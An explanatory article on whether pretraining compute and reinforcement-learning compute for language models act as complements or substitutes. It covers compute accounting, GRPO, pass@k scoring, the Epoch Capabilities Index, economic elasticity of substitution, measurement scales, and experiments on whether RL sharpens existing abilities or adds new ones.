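# Whether pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute are complements or substitutes

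## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and how the compute for each is counted

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. During reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded attempts more likely. Both stages use large amounts of computing power, or compute, and a developer with a fixed supply has to decide how much to give each. The best split depends on how the two stages interact, and measuring that interaction requires an agreed way to count the compute and score the resulting model.

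### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining uses text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next tokens. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, describes a main pretraining phase of 30 trillion tokens on about 8,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, followed by another 3.55 trillion tokens to strengthen areas such as science, mathematics and code.

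Pretraining produces a base model. The model has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has not learned from pretraining how to behave towards a user or work through a long problem.

Developers judge a base model by how well it predicts text that it never saw in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that the model gives "really" a probability of 0.5 after "I", gives "like" 0.25 after "I really", and gives "chocolate" 0.8 after "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

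(−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 − ln 0.8) / 3 = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77

Pretraining loss, cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity are all names for this number, and lower is better. Its exponential is the perplexity, here about 2.2, which means that the model predicts as well as if it were guessing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats a predictor and a compressor of text as the same thing, since good prediction allows a text to be stored in less space. Very different models can have similar losses. OpenAI's approximate figures on held-out code, as reported by Aubard (2026) in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, are 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a difference that corresponds to an increase in the typical probability of the correct token from only about 37% to 40%.

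Loss is useful for separating pretraining from RL. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on RL, so it describes the base model alone, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is hard to compare between companies, though, because a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or dataset gives a different score, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

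Loss also falls predictably as compute grows. Microsoft AI fits loss L with the curve L = A·C^(−α) + E, where C is pretraining compute, E is a floor that loss cannot go below, and A and α are constants that depend on the architecture and the data. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the remaining distance to the floor by the same factor, so each further improvement of a given size takes more compute than the last.

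### One step of reinforcement learning

Most developers follow pretraining with a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on worked examples of good answers. Some skip this stage, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did when it applied RL directly to a base model to make R1-Zero (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*).

RL for language models began with rewards based on human preferences. Most of the compute now goes to RL on tasks with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a program that must pass its tests. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides each step of such an RL run into generating attempts, rewarding them and training on the result. Chess puzzles are a clear example of a checkable task. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026)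 pretrained small language models on the moves of human games, then used puzzles for fine-tuning and RL.

The model receives a position and writes eight attempts, each a stretch of reasoning followed by the moves it chooses. The attempts differ because the model samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. A simple program compares the moves with the solution and gives a reward of 1 if every move matches and 0 otherwise. The RL algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failures less probable, limiting how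 much any one step can change the model.

Shen and colleagues ran between 1,000 and 5,000 steps, each with eight attempts at 256 puzzles, or 2,048 attempts. The longest runs made about ten million attempts, many of which may have taught the model little. When all eight attempts at a puzzle fail, or all eight succeed, every attempt scores the group average and the update gets no signal from that puzzle. How often this happens at the start of RL depends on the pretrained model.

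### What RL compute consists of

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on the numbers inside the model. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* gives the standard approximation that running a model with N parameters over one token takes about 2N FLOP. Training on that token also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about 4N more, for a total of 6N. Pretraining on T tokens therefore takes about 6NT FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as Microsoft AI's does, N counts only the active ones. That model has 35 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens in the main phase of pretraining, which therefore took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

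RL adds the compute needed to generate the text. Shen and colleagues count 10N per token: 2N to generate an attempt, 2N to run a frozen reference copy of the model that keeps the trained one from drifting too far, and 6N for the update. Many recipes omit the reference copy, which brings the total to 8N, the figure that *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2N for each token the model samples and 6N for each token it trains on. Counting them separately changes the total when a run discards some attempts or trains on the same ones repeatedly.

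By this count, generation accounts for a quarter of RL's FLOP (2N out of 8N), but it takes up a much larger share of the hardware and training time. In the 80-GPU runs of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), 64 GPUs only generated attempts while 16 updated the weights. He et al. found that generation took 84% of training time on code and 91% on mathematics, and more than 95% when they allowed answers of 32,000 tokens or longer.

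Generation uses GPUs inefficiently because a model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must read back a stored record of everything before it. Memory speed limits the process, and much of the chip's capacity for arithmetic goes unused. Attempts also differ in length, and in a simple system the update has to wait for the longest. He et al. found that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Better scheduling recovers part of the loss, so the GPU-hours of an RL run depend on its engineering as well as its design. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports GPU-hours for the same 2,048 attempts at two batch sizes. Generation took 1.60 GPU-hours in small batches and 0.76 in larger ones, while the update took 0.57.

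The formula leaves out some compute. When no program can check an answer, developers often use another language model as a grader, which needs its own compute. Lambert also lists monitoring models' reasoning, which OpenAI estimated adds about 20% to the computation being monitored, and the length of modern tasks. In a production run at Microsoft AI, the median software-engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and 249 turns.

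All this affects the RL share, which is RL compute divided by the total for both stages. In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 900 units of FLOP on pretraining and 100 on RL. Each GPU gets through one unit an hour when it is training, and RL uses four generating GPUs for every one that updates the model, as in the 80-GPU runs. An hour of GPU time costs a dollar, but the developer generates on older chips at half that price.

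| Unit | Pretraining | RL: generating | RL: updating | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 900 | 25 | 75 | 10% |
| GPU-hours | 900 | 300 | 75 | 29% |
| Dollars | 900 | 150 | 75 | 20% |

The RL share of the same training run can therefore be correctly given as 10%, 20% or 29%, depending on how compute is counted. The often-repeated figure of 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Wolfe quotes, is based on GPU-hours and divides RL compute by pretraining compute rather than by the total. It would probably be lower in FLOP.

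The choice of unit can change the result of a comparison even within pretraining. When Microsoft AI tested a new layer arrangement for its model, it found that the old one would need 0.94 times as much FLOP and 0.73 times as much training time to match it. The new arrangement was therefore only slightly worse in FLOP but clearly worse in time. Shen and colleagues prefer FLOP for comparing the stages because time also depends on how efficiently each stage's software runs. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a company with a fixed number of GPUs is limited by GPU-hours, and the optimal split in FLOP may not be optimal for its cluster.

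### Scoring the finished model

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and its attempts are independent, pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

Two models with the same average pass@1 on a test can have very different pass@16 scores. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A model that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@16 is almost 100%. The second model only needs to become more reliable, while the first lacks the ability to solve half the problems. RL may be good at improving reliability and bad at adding abilities, or the reverse, so a finding about the value of RL compute can depend on which score the researchers chose.

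Single tests are too narrow for comparing frontier models and go out of date too quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, and uses the gap between them to predict the model's score. Not every model has to take every test, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web digest on the method.

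On this scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. GPT-4 scores 126, with an interval from 115 to 133, so the early scores are rather imprecise. A more serious problem is that ten points near the bottom of the scale may not represent as much added ability as ten near the top, because the statistical model determines what a point means. A claim that RL adds the same number of points to a weak and a strong base model therefore depends partly on the scale.

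Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI, and has included it in the reports accompanying its new models since Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The AECI uses around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a companion digest page, *Epoch AI*. Its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public ECI.

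### How the question arose

Up to GPT-4, in March 2023, better models came mainly from larger pretraining runs, and scaling laws let developers predict the loss of a big run from small ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which were trained with RL to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. GPT-4.5, a much larger pretraining effort, came out in February 2025 and scored 137, below the 142 that the full o1 had reached two months earlier, and attention moved to RL. Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's loss figures as showing that its base models, apart from GPT-4.5, changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026),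 a LessWrong post, attributes this to two years of accumulated research and spare compute arriving together. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161 on the ECI.

These models had better base models and more RL, so we cannot tell from their scores alone how much each stage contributed, or whether either would have achieved as much without the other. Suppose a developer had ten times as much compute for its next model. Would a better base model make each hour of RL more useful, so that the developer should expand both? Or could more RL replace the larger pretraining run, and how far could that go before the weaker base model limited performance?

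## What complement and substitute mean for two kinds of compute

Pretraining compute and RL compute could be both complements and substitutes. A larger pretraining run might make each hour of RL more productive, while a developer who could not afford that run might reach the same capability with more RL. The two terms therefore need definitions, which developers rarely give in public. In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (February 2025), OpenAI wrote that pretraining and reasoning "will complement each other". Mark Chen, a research leader at the company, told the newsletter Big Technology that a model needs "knowledge to build reasoning on top of" and cannot learn to reason from scratch.

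Remarks like these might mean that RL achieves nothing without some pretraining, that it achieves more with more pretraining, or that no amount of RL can make up for too little pretraining. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Economists faced the same problem in the 1930s when they studied how consumers trade one good for another, and their definitions also apply to compute.

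### Isoquants and the exchange rate between stages

Let S(P, R) be the capability score of a model with P units of pretraining compute and R units of RL compute. Suppose that more of either raises the score, and that the data, the algorithms and the RL tasks stay the same. An isoquant is the set of all combinations of P and R that give the same score. It slopes downwards on a graph of R against P, because a model with less pretraining needs more RL to reach the same score.

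The slope is the exchange rate between the two inputs. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, called it the marginal rate of substitution: the quantity of one good that just compensates a consumer for losing a marginal unit of the other. For compute, it is the extra RL needed to make up for one lost unit of pretraining:

MRS = (∂S/∂P) / (∂S/∂R)

If the last unit of pretraining added 0.2 points and the last unit of RL added 0.1, the rate is 2. It normally rises as a developer moves along the isoquant towards more RL and less pretraining. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how quickly:

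σ = (percentage change in R/P) / (percentage change in MRS), along an isoquant

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, a 1% rise in the ratio of RL to pretraining compute raises the amount of RL compute needed to replace the next unit of pretraining compute by 0.5%. If σ is 0.5, that amount rises by 2%. In Hicks and Allen's account, perfect substitutes have straight isoquants and an infinite elasticity, while goods that must be used in fixed proportions have right-angled isoquants and an elasticity of zero.

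### Four forms the relationship could take

Perfect substitutes follow the formula

S = f(P + kR)

where f is any increasing function and k is a constant. One unit of RL always does the work of k units of pretraining, so a developer should put the whole budget into whichever is cheaper for the work it does. This cannot hold over the full range. As Shen and colleagues point out, a language model with random weights would almost never earn a reward, so RL always starts from a pretrained model. It could still hold roughly over a narrow range, and it would then favour weak bases. Suppose S = 10 log₁₀(P + kR), and an RL run is worth 900 units of pretraining. It lifts a base model with 100 units from 20 points to 30, but a base model with 900 units only from 29.5 to 32.6.

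On the additive reading, RL adds the same number of points whatever the base model:

S = a log P + b log R

One reference example is S = 10 log₁₀ P + 5 log₁₀ R, where S is a model's score, P is its pretraining compute and R is its RL compute. The coefficients are illustrative, not estimates. Ten times the pretraining compute adds 10 points and ten times the RL compute adds 5, so matching a tenfold increase in pretraining compute takes 100 times the RL compute. This tradeoff is the same at every level of P and R.

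The rate in FLOP is not constant, because the MRS is 2R/P. When a developer uses a tenth as much compute for RL as for pretraining, 0.2 FLOP of RL replaces one FLOP of pretraining. When the two amounts are equal it takes 2 FLOP, and when RL compute is ten times larger it takes 20. RL therefore replaces pretraining efficiently while the amount of RL is small, and less efficiently as it grows. Because the MRS is proportional to R/P, the elasticity of substitution is 1, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. This function can't describe models that have had no RL, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

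The multiplicative reading adds a positive interaction term:

S = a log P + b log R + c log P log R, with c > 0

Now a decade of RL adds b + c log P points, which is more for a stronger base. The scaling law that Shen and colleagues fitted to their chess models has this structure. It predicts pass@1 from a term that depends on pretraining loss, plus a slope multiplied by the decades of RL compute, and the slope rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use the same kind of term for a different pair of inputs, pretraining compute C and the number of attempts k at a coding problem. Where Q is pass@k, their formula is

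log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

They included the last term because extra attempts had a larger effect on models with more pretraining.

With an interaction term, b can be interpreted only relative to a reference level of pretraining compute. Measuring pretraining compute in units ten times smaller raises log₁₀ P by one everywhere, so b must fall by c to keep the predictions the same. A published value of "points per decade of RL" therefore applies only to base models of a stated size.

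A modest interaction can matter a great deal when compute changes by a large factor. With an interaction of one point, the reference example becomes S = 10p + 5r + pr, where p and r are the decades (factors of ten) of pretraining and RL compute above or below some starting developer. If the developer cuts pretraining compute by a factor of ten, each decade of RL adds 4 points instead of 5, and replacing the lost 10 points takes 2.5 decades, or about 316 times the RL compute instead of 100. If the cut is a factor of 100, each decade of RL adds only 3 points, and replacing the lost 20 points takes 6.7 decades, or nearly five million times the RL compute, compared with 10,000 times without the interaction.

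Finally, the constant-elasticity form combines the two inputs into a single quantity E and lets σ take any value from zero to infinity:

E = [αP^ρ + (1 − α)R^ρ]^(1/ρ), S = f(E), σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

α is the weight on pretraining. When ρ = 1, the two inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, E becomes the smaller of P and R. The table shows the score, S = 10 log₁₀ E, as RL compute grows, with pretraining fixed at 100 units and the inputs weighted equally.

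| σ | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 12.6 | 20 | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 20 | 26.4 | 34.8 |
| ∞ (perfect substitutes) | 17.0 | 17.4 | 20 | 27.4 | 37.0 |

With σ = 0.5, no amount of RL can take this model above 23.01 points, because pretraining limits its score. Every σ below 1 produces a ceiling. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but a model with no RL would score zero. When σ is above 1, a model can score above zero with only one of the two inputs, and at σ = 2 a model with no RL still scores 14.

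The rows are almost indistinguishable near R = 100, so if a developer has trained all its models with similar proportions of the two inputs, its data will fit σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 nearly equally well.

Estimates of σ also depend on how the inputs are measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits the constant-elasticity form to research compute and research labour at AI companies. When the input is raw compute, the estimate is 2.58, so compute and researchers replace each other easily. When the input is the number of frontier-scale experiments that compute could support, the estimate is −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the standard error is 0.18, so the result is compatible with zero, which means fixed proportions. The choice of measure could also affect estimates for pretraining and RL compute. Switching from FLOP to GPU-hours does not change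 σ if each stage has a constant conversion rate, but it does if larger RL runs use their GPUs more or less efficiently.

### A constant gain can also be a constant multiplier

Suppose that a base model's score is a log₁₀ P + d, and that RL then adds g points whatever the base. Since g = a log₁₀(10^(g/a)), the score after RL is

a log₁₀ P + d + g = a log₁₀(10^(g/a) × P) + d

If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds a points to a model's score and an RL run adds g points, the RL-trained model gets the same score as a base model with 10^(g/a) times as much pretraining compute. When a is 10, an RL run that adds 5 points multiplies effective pretraining compute by 3.2, and one that adds 10 points multiplies it by 10.

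"RL adds a constant number of points" and "RL multiplies effective pretraining compute by a constant factor" are therefore the same claim whenever the score is linear in log P. Many disputes are between people who describe RL's effect in these two ways but would predict the same score for every model. Someone who thinks in points will say that RL is a fixed bonus and does not interact with pretraining. Someone who thinks in compute will say that RL is worth more in larger runs, because a multiplier of 3.2 gives a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP the equivalent of another 2.2 × 10²⁵, and gives a developer with 10²⁶ FLOP ten times that.

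Effective compute is a common unit for this kind of comparison. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses Epoch AI's definition, which measures an improvement by the increase in scale that would have produced the same performance without it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) assumes that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute only through their product, so an algorithmic improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. It also cites evidence that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been faster at frontier scale than at small scale. If so, the factor grows with compute, and experiments on small models would understate it.

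When the score is not linear in log P, an RL gain that is constant in points is equivalent to different multiples of pretraining compute at different scales. For example, if a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points for small runs but only 5 for large ones, a constant 5-point gain from RL is equivalent to 3.2 times as much pretraining compute for the small runs and 10 times as much for the large ones.

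Accuracy on a benchmark is never linear in log P for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that on most benchmarks the accuracy Q follows an S-shaped curve, −log Q = A/C^α. If RL multiplies effective pretraining compute by the constant factor that halves −log Q on this curve, the new accuracy is the square root of the old one. A base model at 4% then goes to 20%, one at 25% goes to 50%, and one at 81% goes to 90%, which are gains of 16, 25 and 9 points. Although the multiplier is the same for all three, comparing the two weaker models would suggest that RL helps strong bases more, and comparing the two stronger models would suggest the opposite.

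### The size of the gain depends on the scale

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds suit accuracy because they have no upper limit. Suppose RL adds one unit of log-odds to any model, and each unit doubles the length of task a model can complete. The weak base model starts at 50% accuracy and the strong one at 88%.

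| Scale | Weak base, before and after RL | Strong base, before and after RL | Which gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% → 73% | 88% → 95% | Weak |
| Log-odds | 0 → 1 | 2 → 3 | Equal |
| Task length | 1 hour → 2 hours | 4 hours → 8 hours | Strong |

All three rows describe the same two models and the same RL. The claim that RL helps stronger base models more is false on the first scale and true on the last, and both scales are valid.

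Even two similar S-shaped curves can give different results. Statisticians often use the probit scale, based on the normal distribution, in place of log-odds. The two models' gains are equal in log-odds, but on the probit scale the weak model gains 0.62 units and the strong one 0.49. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper on how repeating a statement affects whether people believe it, makes the general point that two factors can be additive on one scale and interact on another.

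Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which the percentage of correct answers falls more between 5 and 20 seconds under one condition than under another. He then interpreted the same data using four possible curves relating the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer. With two of the curves, forgetting was faster in the first condition. With the third it was equally fast in both, and with the fourth it was faster in the second.

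He concluded that if all we know is that the score rises with the underlying ability, we can safely interpret only crossover interactions. For pretraining and RL, a crossover would mean that the weaker base overtakes the stronger one after the same RL, or that RL improves one and damages the other. People who say that RL helps strong bases more usually mean neither of these. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues call interactions that do not cross over "removable." Their survey 33 years later, *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (2011), collected examples of researchers at risk of drawing false conclusions from such interactions.

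Loftus showed that if each further improvement in ability adds less to the score, a larger score gain at the top of the scale still means a larger gain in ability, but a smaller score gain there is ambiguous. Accuracy above 50% normally follows this pattern. So if RL adds more accuracy points to a base model at 80% than to one at 60%, that is fairly good evidence of an interaction, and if it adds fewer, that is weak evidence against one. Shen and colleagues met the ambiguous case on their easy chess puzzles, where strong models were close to the maximum score and their estimated RL slopes shrank as a result. They fitted their main law to puzzles of intermediate difficulty instead, and describe the link between slope and pretraining as a local trend. At very low accuracies, each further improvement in ability adds more to the score, so a larger gain for the stronger base is the ambiguous result.

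*Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ordinal scales, which only rank things, from interval scales, such as calendar dates, on which differences are comparable. Comparing two gains makes sense only on an interval scale. The ECI is an interval scale only by construction, so equal gains in ECI points need not be equal gains in whatever a reader cares about.

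The measured gain from extra compute can depend heavily on the scale used for capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, and on that definition 1% more compute gives about 6.5% more capability. If capability is measured by the ECI itself, the same 1% would raise a model at 150 by about 0.065 points, or 0.04%. Redwood Research speculates that each tenfold increase in effective compute could improve an AI's rank among human professionals by a constant factor, or alternatively move it up by a constant 1.2 standard deviations. A constant gain in standard deviations is an accelerating gain in rank. In a profession of two million people, going from two to three standard deviations above the median means moving from about rank 50,000 to rank 2,700, a factor of 19, and going from three to four means moving to rank 63, a factor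 of 43.

Drug researchers face the same problem when they ask whether two drugs do more together than apart. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default scale for bounded data, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. Experiments on pretraining and RL would be easier to compare if researchers followed the same advice.

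### Positive interactions and low elasticities

The elasticity of substitution does not have this problem. If we replace the score S with any increasing function g(S), models with equal scores still have equal scores, so every isoquant stays where it was. The exchange rate also stays the same, because the factor g′(S) appears in both its numerator and its denominator and cancels out. In the reference example, if 10 points correspond to a doubling of task length, then 10 times the pretraining and 100 times the RL still have the same effect, since each doubles task length.

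Hicks and Allen made this argument about utility. Earlier economists had called two goods complementary if more of one raised the marginal utility of the other, which is a positive interaction. But consumers' choices show only which bundles they prefer, so an economist could label successive levels of satisfaction 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 equally well, and the choice of labels could reverse the test's result. Hicks and Allen instead used the rates at which a consumer would trade one good for the other while staying equally satisfied.

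A positive interaction and a low elasticity of substitution can each occur without the other. If a model's score is S = (P + R)², where P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute, an RL run of 100 units adds 30,000 points to a base model with 100 units of pretraining and 50,000 to one with 200. RL helps the stronger base model more, yet the developer could replace each unit of RL with a unit of pretraining and get the same score. If instead S = 100 − 1,000/P − 1,000/R, raising RL compute from 100 units to 200 adds 5 points to every base model, so there is no interaction. But the elasticity σ is 0.5, and a developer with 100 units of pretraining cannot score above 90 however much RL it uses.

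The multiplicative reading is a less extreme case. Its formula factorises:

S + ab/c = c (log P + b/c)(log R + a/c)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so on the scale log(S + ab/c) the interaction disappears and RL adds the same amount to every base. The interaction still affects the isoquants. In the earlier example with c = 1, σ at the starting point is about 0.95, just below the value of 1 in the additive reading, and replacing two decades of pretraining takes 6.7 decades of RL on either scale. Without choosing a scale, an experimenter can establish whether the exchange rate, in decades, changes along the isoquant.

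Changing the benchmark, unlike changing the scale, may put the models in a different order. Shen and colleagues found that RL steadily raised pass@1 on their chess puzzles, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. More RL can therefore replace some pretraining on pass@1 but hardly any on pass@16. Because there is no single elasticity for "capability", an estimate applies only to the ability the researchers measured.

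### Which questions need which notion

Isoquants can be used to work out whether a developer with a weaker base model can catch up through RL, and at what cost. They can also be used to divide a fixed budget, since the best split is where the exchange rate between the stages equals the ratio of their prices. The split that maximises S also maximises any increasing function of S. Neither calculation requires deciding what a point of capability is worth.

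Forecasts depend on the choice of scale. A forecast of how many ECI points ten times the RL compute will add to next year's base model applies only to the ECI, and a forecast in task length could show growing returns where the ECI shows constant ones. The value of RL to a company also depends on the scale. If revenue rises steeply with the length of the tasks a model can finish, a constant gain in log-odds is worth more on a strong base, which is a good commercial reason to use the exponential scale. Unlike utility, capability can have a right scale for a particular purpose.

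If gains from RL are measured in points, whether RL helps stronger base models more can depend on the scoring scale. The compute-equivalent gain avoids this problem. For each base model, it is the factor by which pretraining compute, P, would have to increase to give the same score as the RL run. The question is then whether that factor rises with P. Because the measure compares only models of equal capability, relabelling the score cannot change it. It does require a larger base model that matches the smaller one after RL, or a reliable extrapolation to one, and for some abilities no such base model may exist.

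## How reinforcement learning depends on the pretrained model and where it can replace it

Whether RL compute can replace pretraining compute depends on what RL changes in a model. If RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it already gives occasionally, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and more RL compute cannot fully make up for too little pretraining. If RL can teach abilities the base model lacked, RL compute can partly replace pretraining compute. Researchers have argued for both views, sometimes from similar experiments.

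### Reward reaches only what the model already produces

RL cannot reinforce an answer the model never gives, and the GRPO algorithm gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. If each of eight attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the group includes both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
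|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of eight that give a signal | 0.8% | 7.7% | 57% | 99% | 57% |

A base model that solves 1% of the training problems gets no signal from about 92% of its groups of attempts, while one that solves 10% gets about seven times as many useful groups from the same number of attempts. This is the simplest reason to expect better pretraining to make RL more productive. The advantage shrinks as the base model improves, and a model that solves 90% of its training problems needs harder problems.

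*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested the extreme case with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. The researchers wrote new puzzles and a new programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen the answers in pretraining. In one family of test puzzles, the open 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, made no progress when only fully correct programs earned a reward.

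But a reward can give partial credit. Sun and colleagues first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no full solutions. They then rewarded only full solutions. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but then it abruptly found a strategy that worked and went on to solve the whole family. A well-designed reward can therefore sometimes make up for a base model that initially solves none of the problems.

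The recipe helped little on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of passed tests rose slightly but the model still solved none of them completely. Practice on easier puzzles helped only when they resembled the target. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model well for a family about detecting sequences, while equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. Partial credit is also easy to assign to programs by counting the tests they pass, but grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument takes much more work.

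On this account, it matters more that a base model gives good answers some probability than that its average score is high. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) calls this probability "coverage" and argues on theoretical grounds that post-training needs it to succeed. The paper also argues that next-token prediction raises coverage, although pretraining never rewards a model for solving problems. If so, longer pretraining makes RL more productive even when the pretraining data contain few worked solutions to the problems used in RL.

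Pretraining loss averages over all kinds of text, so a model could get better at predicting recipes without getting better at algebra. *The Coverage Principle* accepts that loss can be a poor guide to later performance, but argues that coverage generalises faster than loss. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments fit this. Across 36 models they had fine-tuned but not yet trained with RL, pretraining loss explained 89% of the variation in pass@16 and 77% in pass@1.

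A base model can also lack good answers for reasons that have little to do with compute. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards suits the first type and working backwards suits the second, though either method can solve both. Copies of the model learned one method or both from 2,048 worked examples, then went through RL on longer problems.

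| Method in the worked examples | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods learned within about 40 steps which one to use for which problem. The other two never learned the method they were missing. This is good evidence that RL depends on earlier training, but weaker evidence that it depends on pretraining compute, because all three models had the same pretraining and the difference came from the mix of examples in a fine-tuning run of an hour or two.

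### Sharpening or new skills

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) makes the case that RL can't go beyond its base model. It compares models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, code and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the science and mathematics problems in Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

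Yue and colleagues also found that on a set of competition problems, the RL-trained model could solve almost none that the base model could not. On the only two problems where they checked, the base model gave high probability to the solutions that the RL-trained model wrote. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but makes its solutions somewhat less varied. Other researchers call this sharpening.

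Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest, and 24 of those had at least one sound solution. A more serious problem is that pass@256 is a lenient measure. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred has a pass@256 of 92% on it. If RL raises its success rate to 50%, pass@256 rises only to nearly 100%, but for a user who asks once, the improvement is close to a new ability. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether a model given much longer RL training would eventually overtake the base model.

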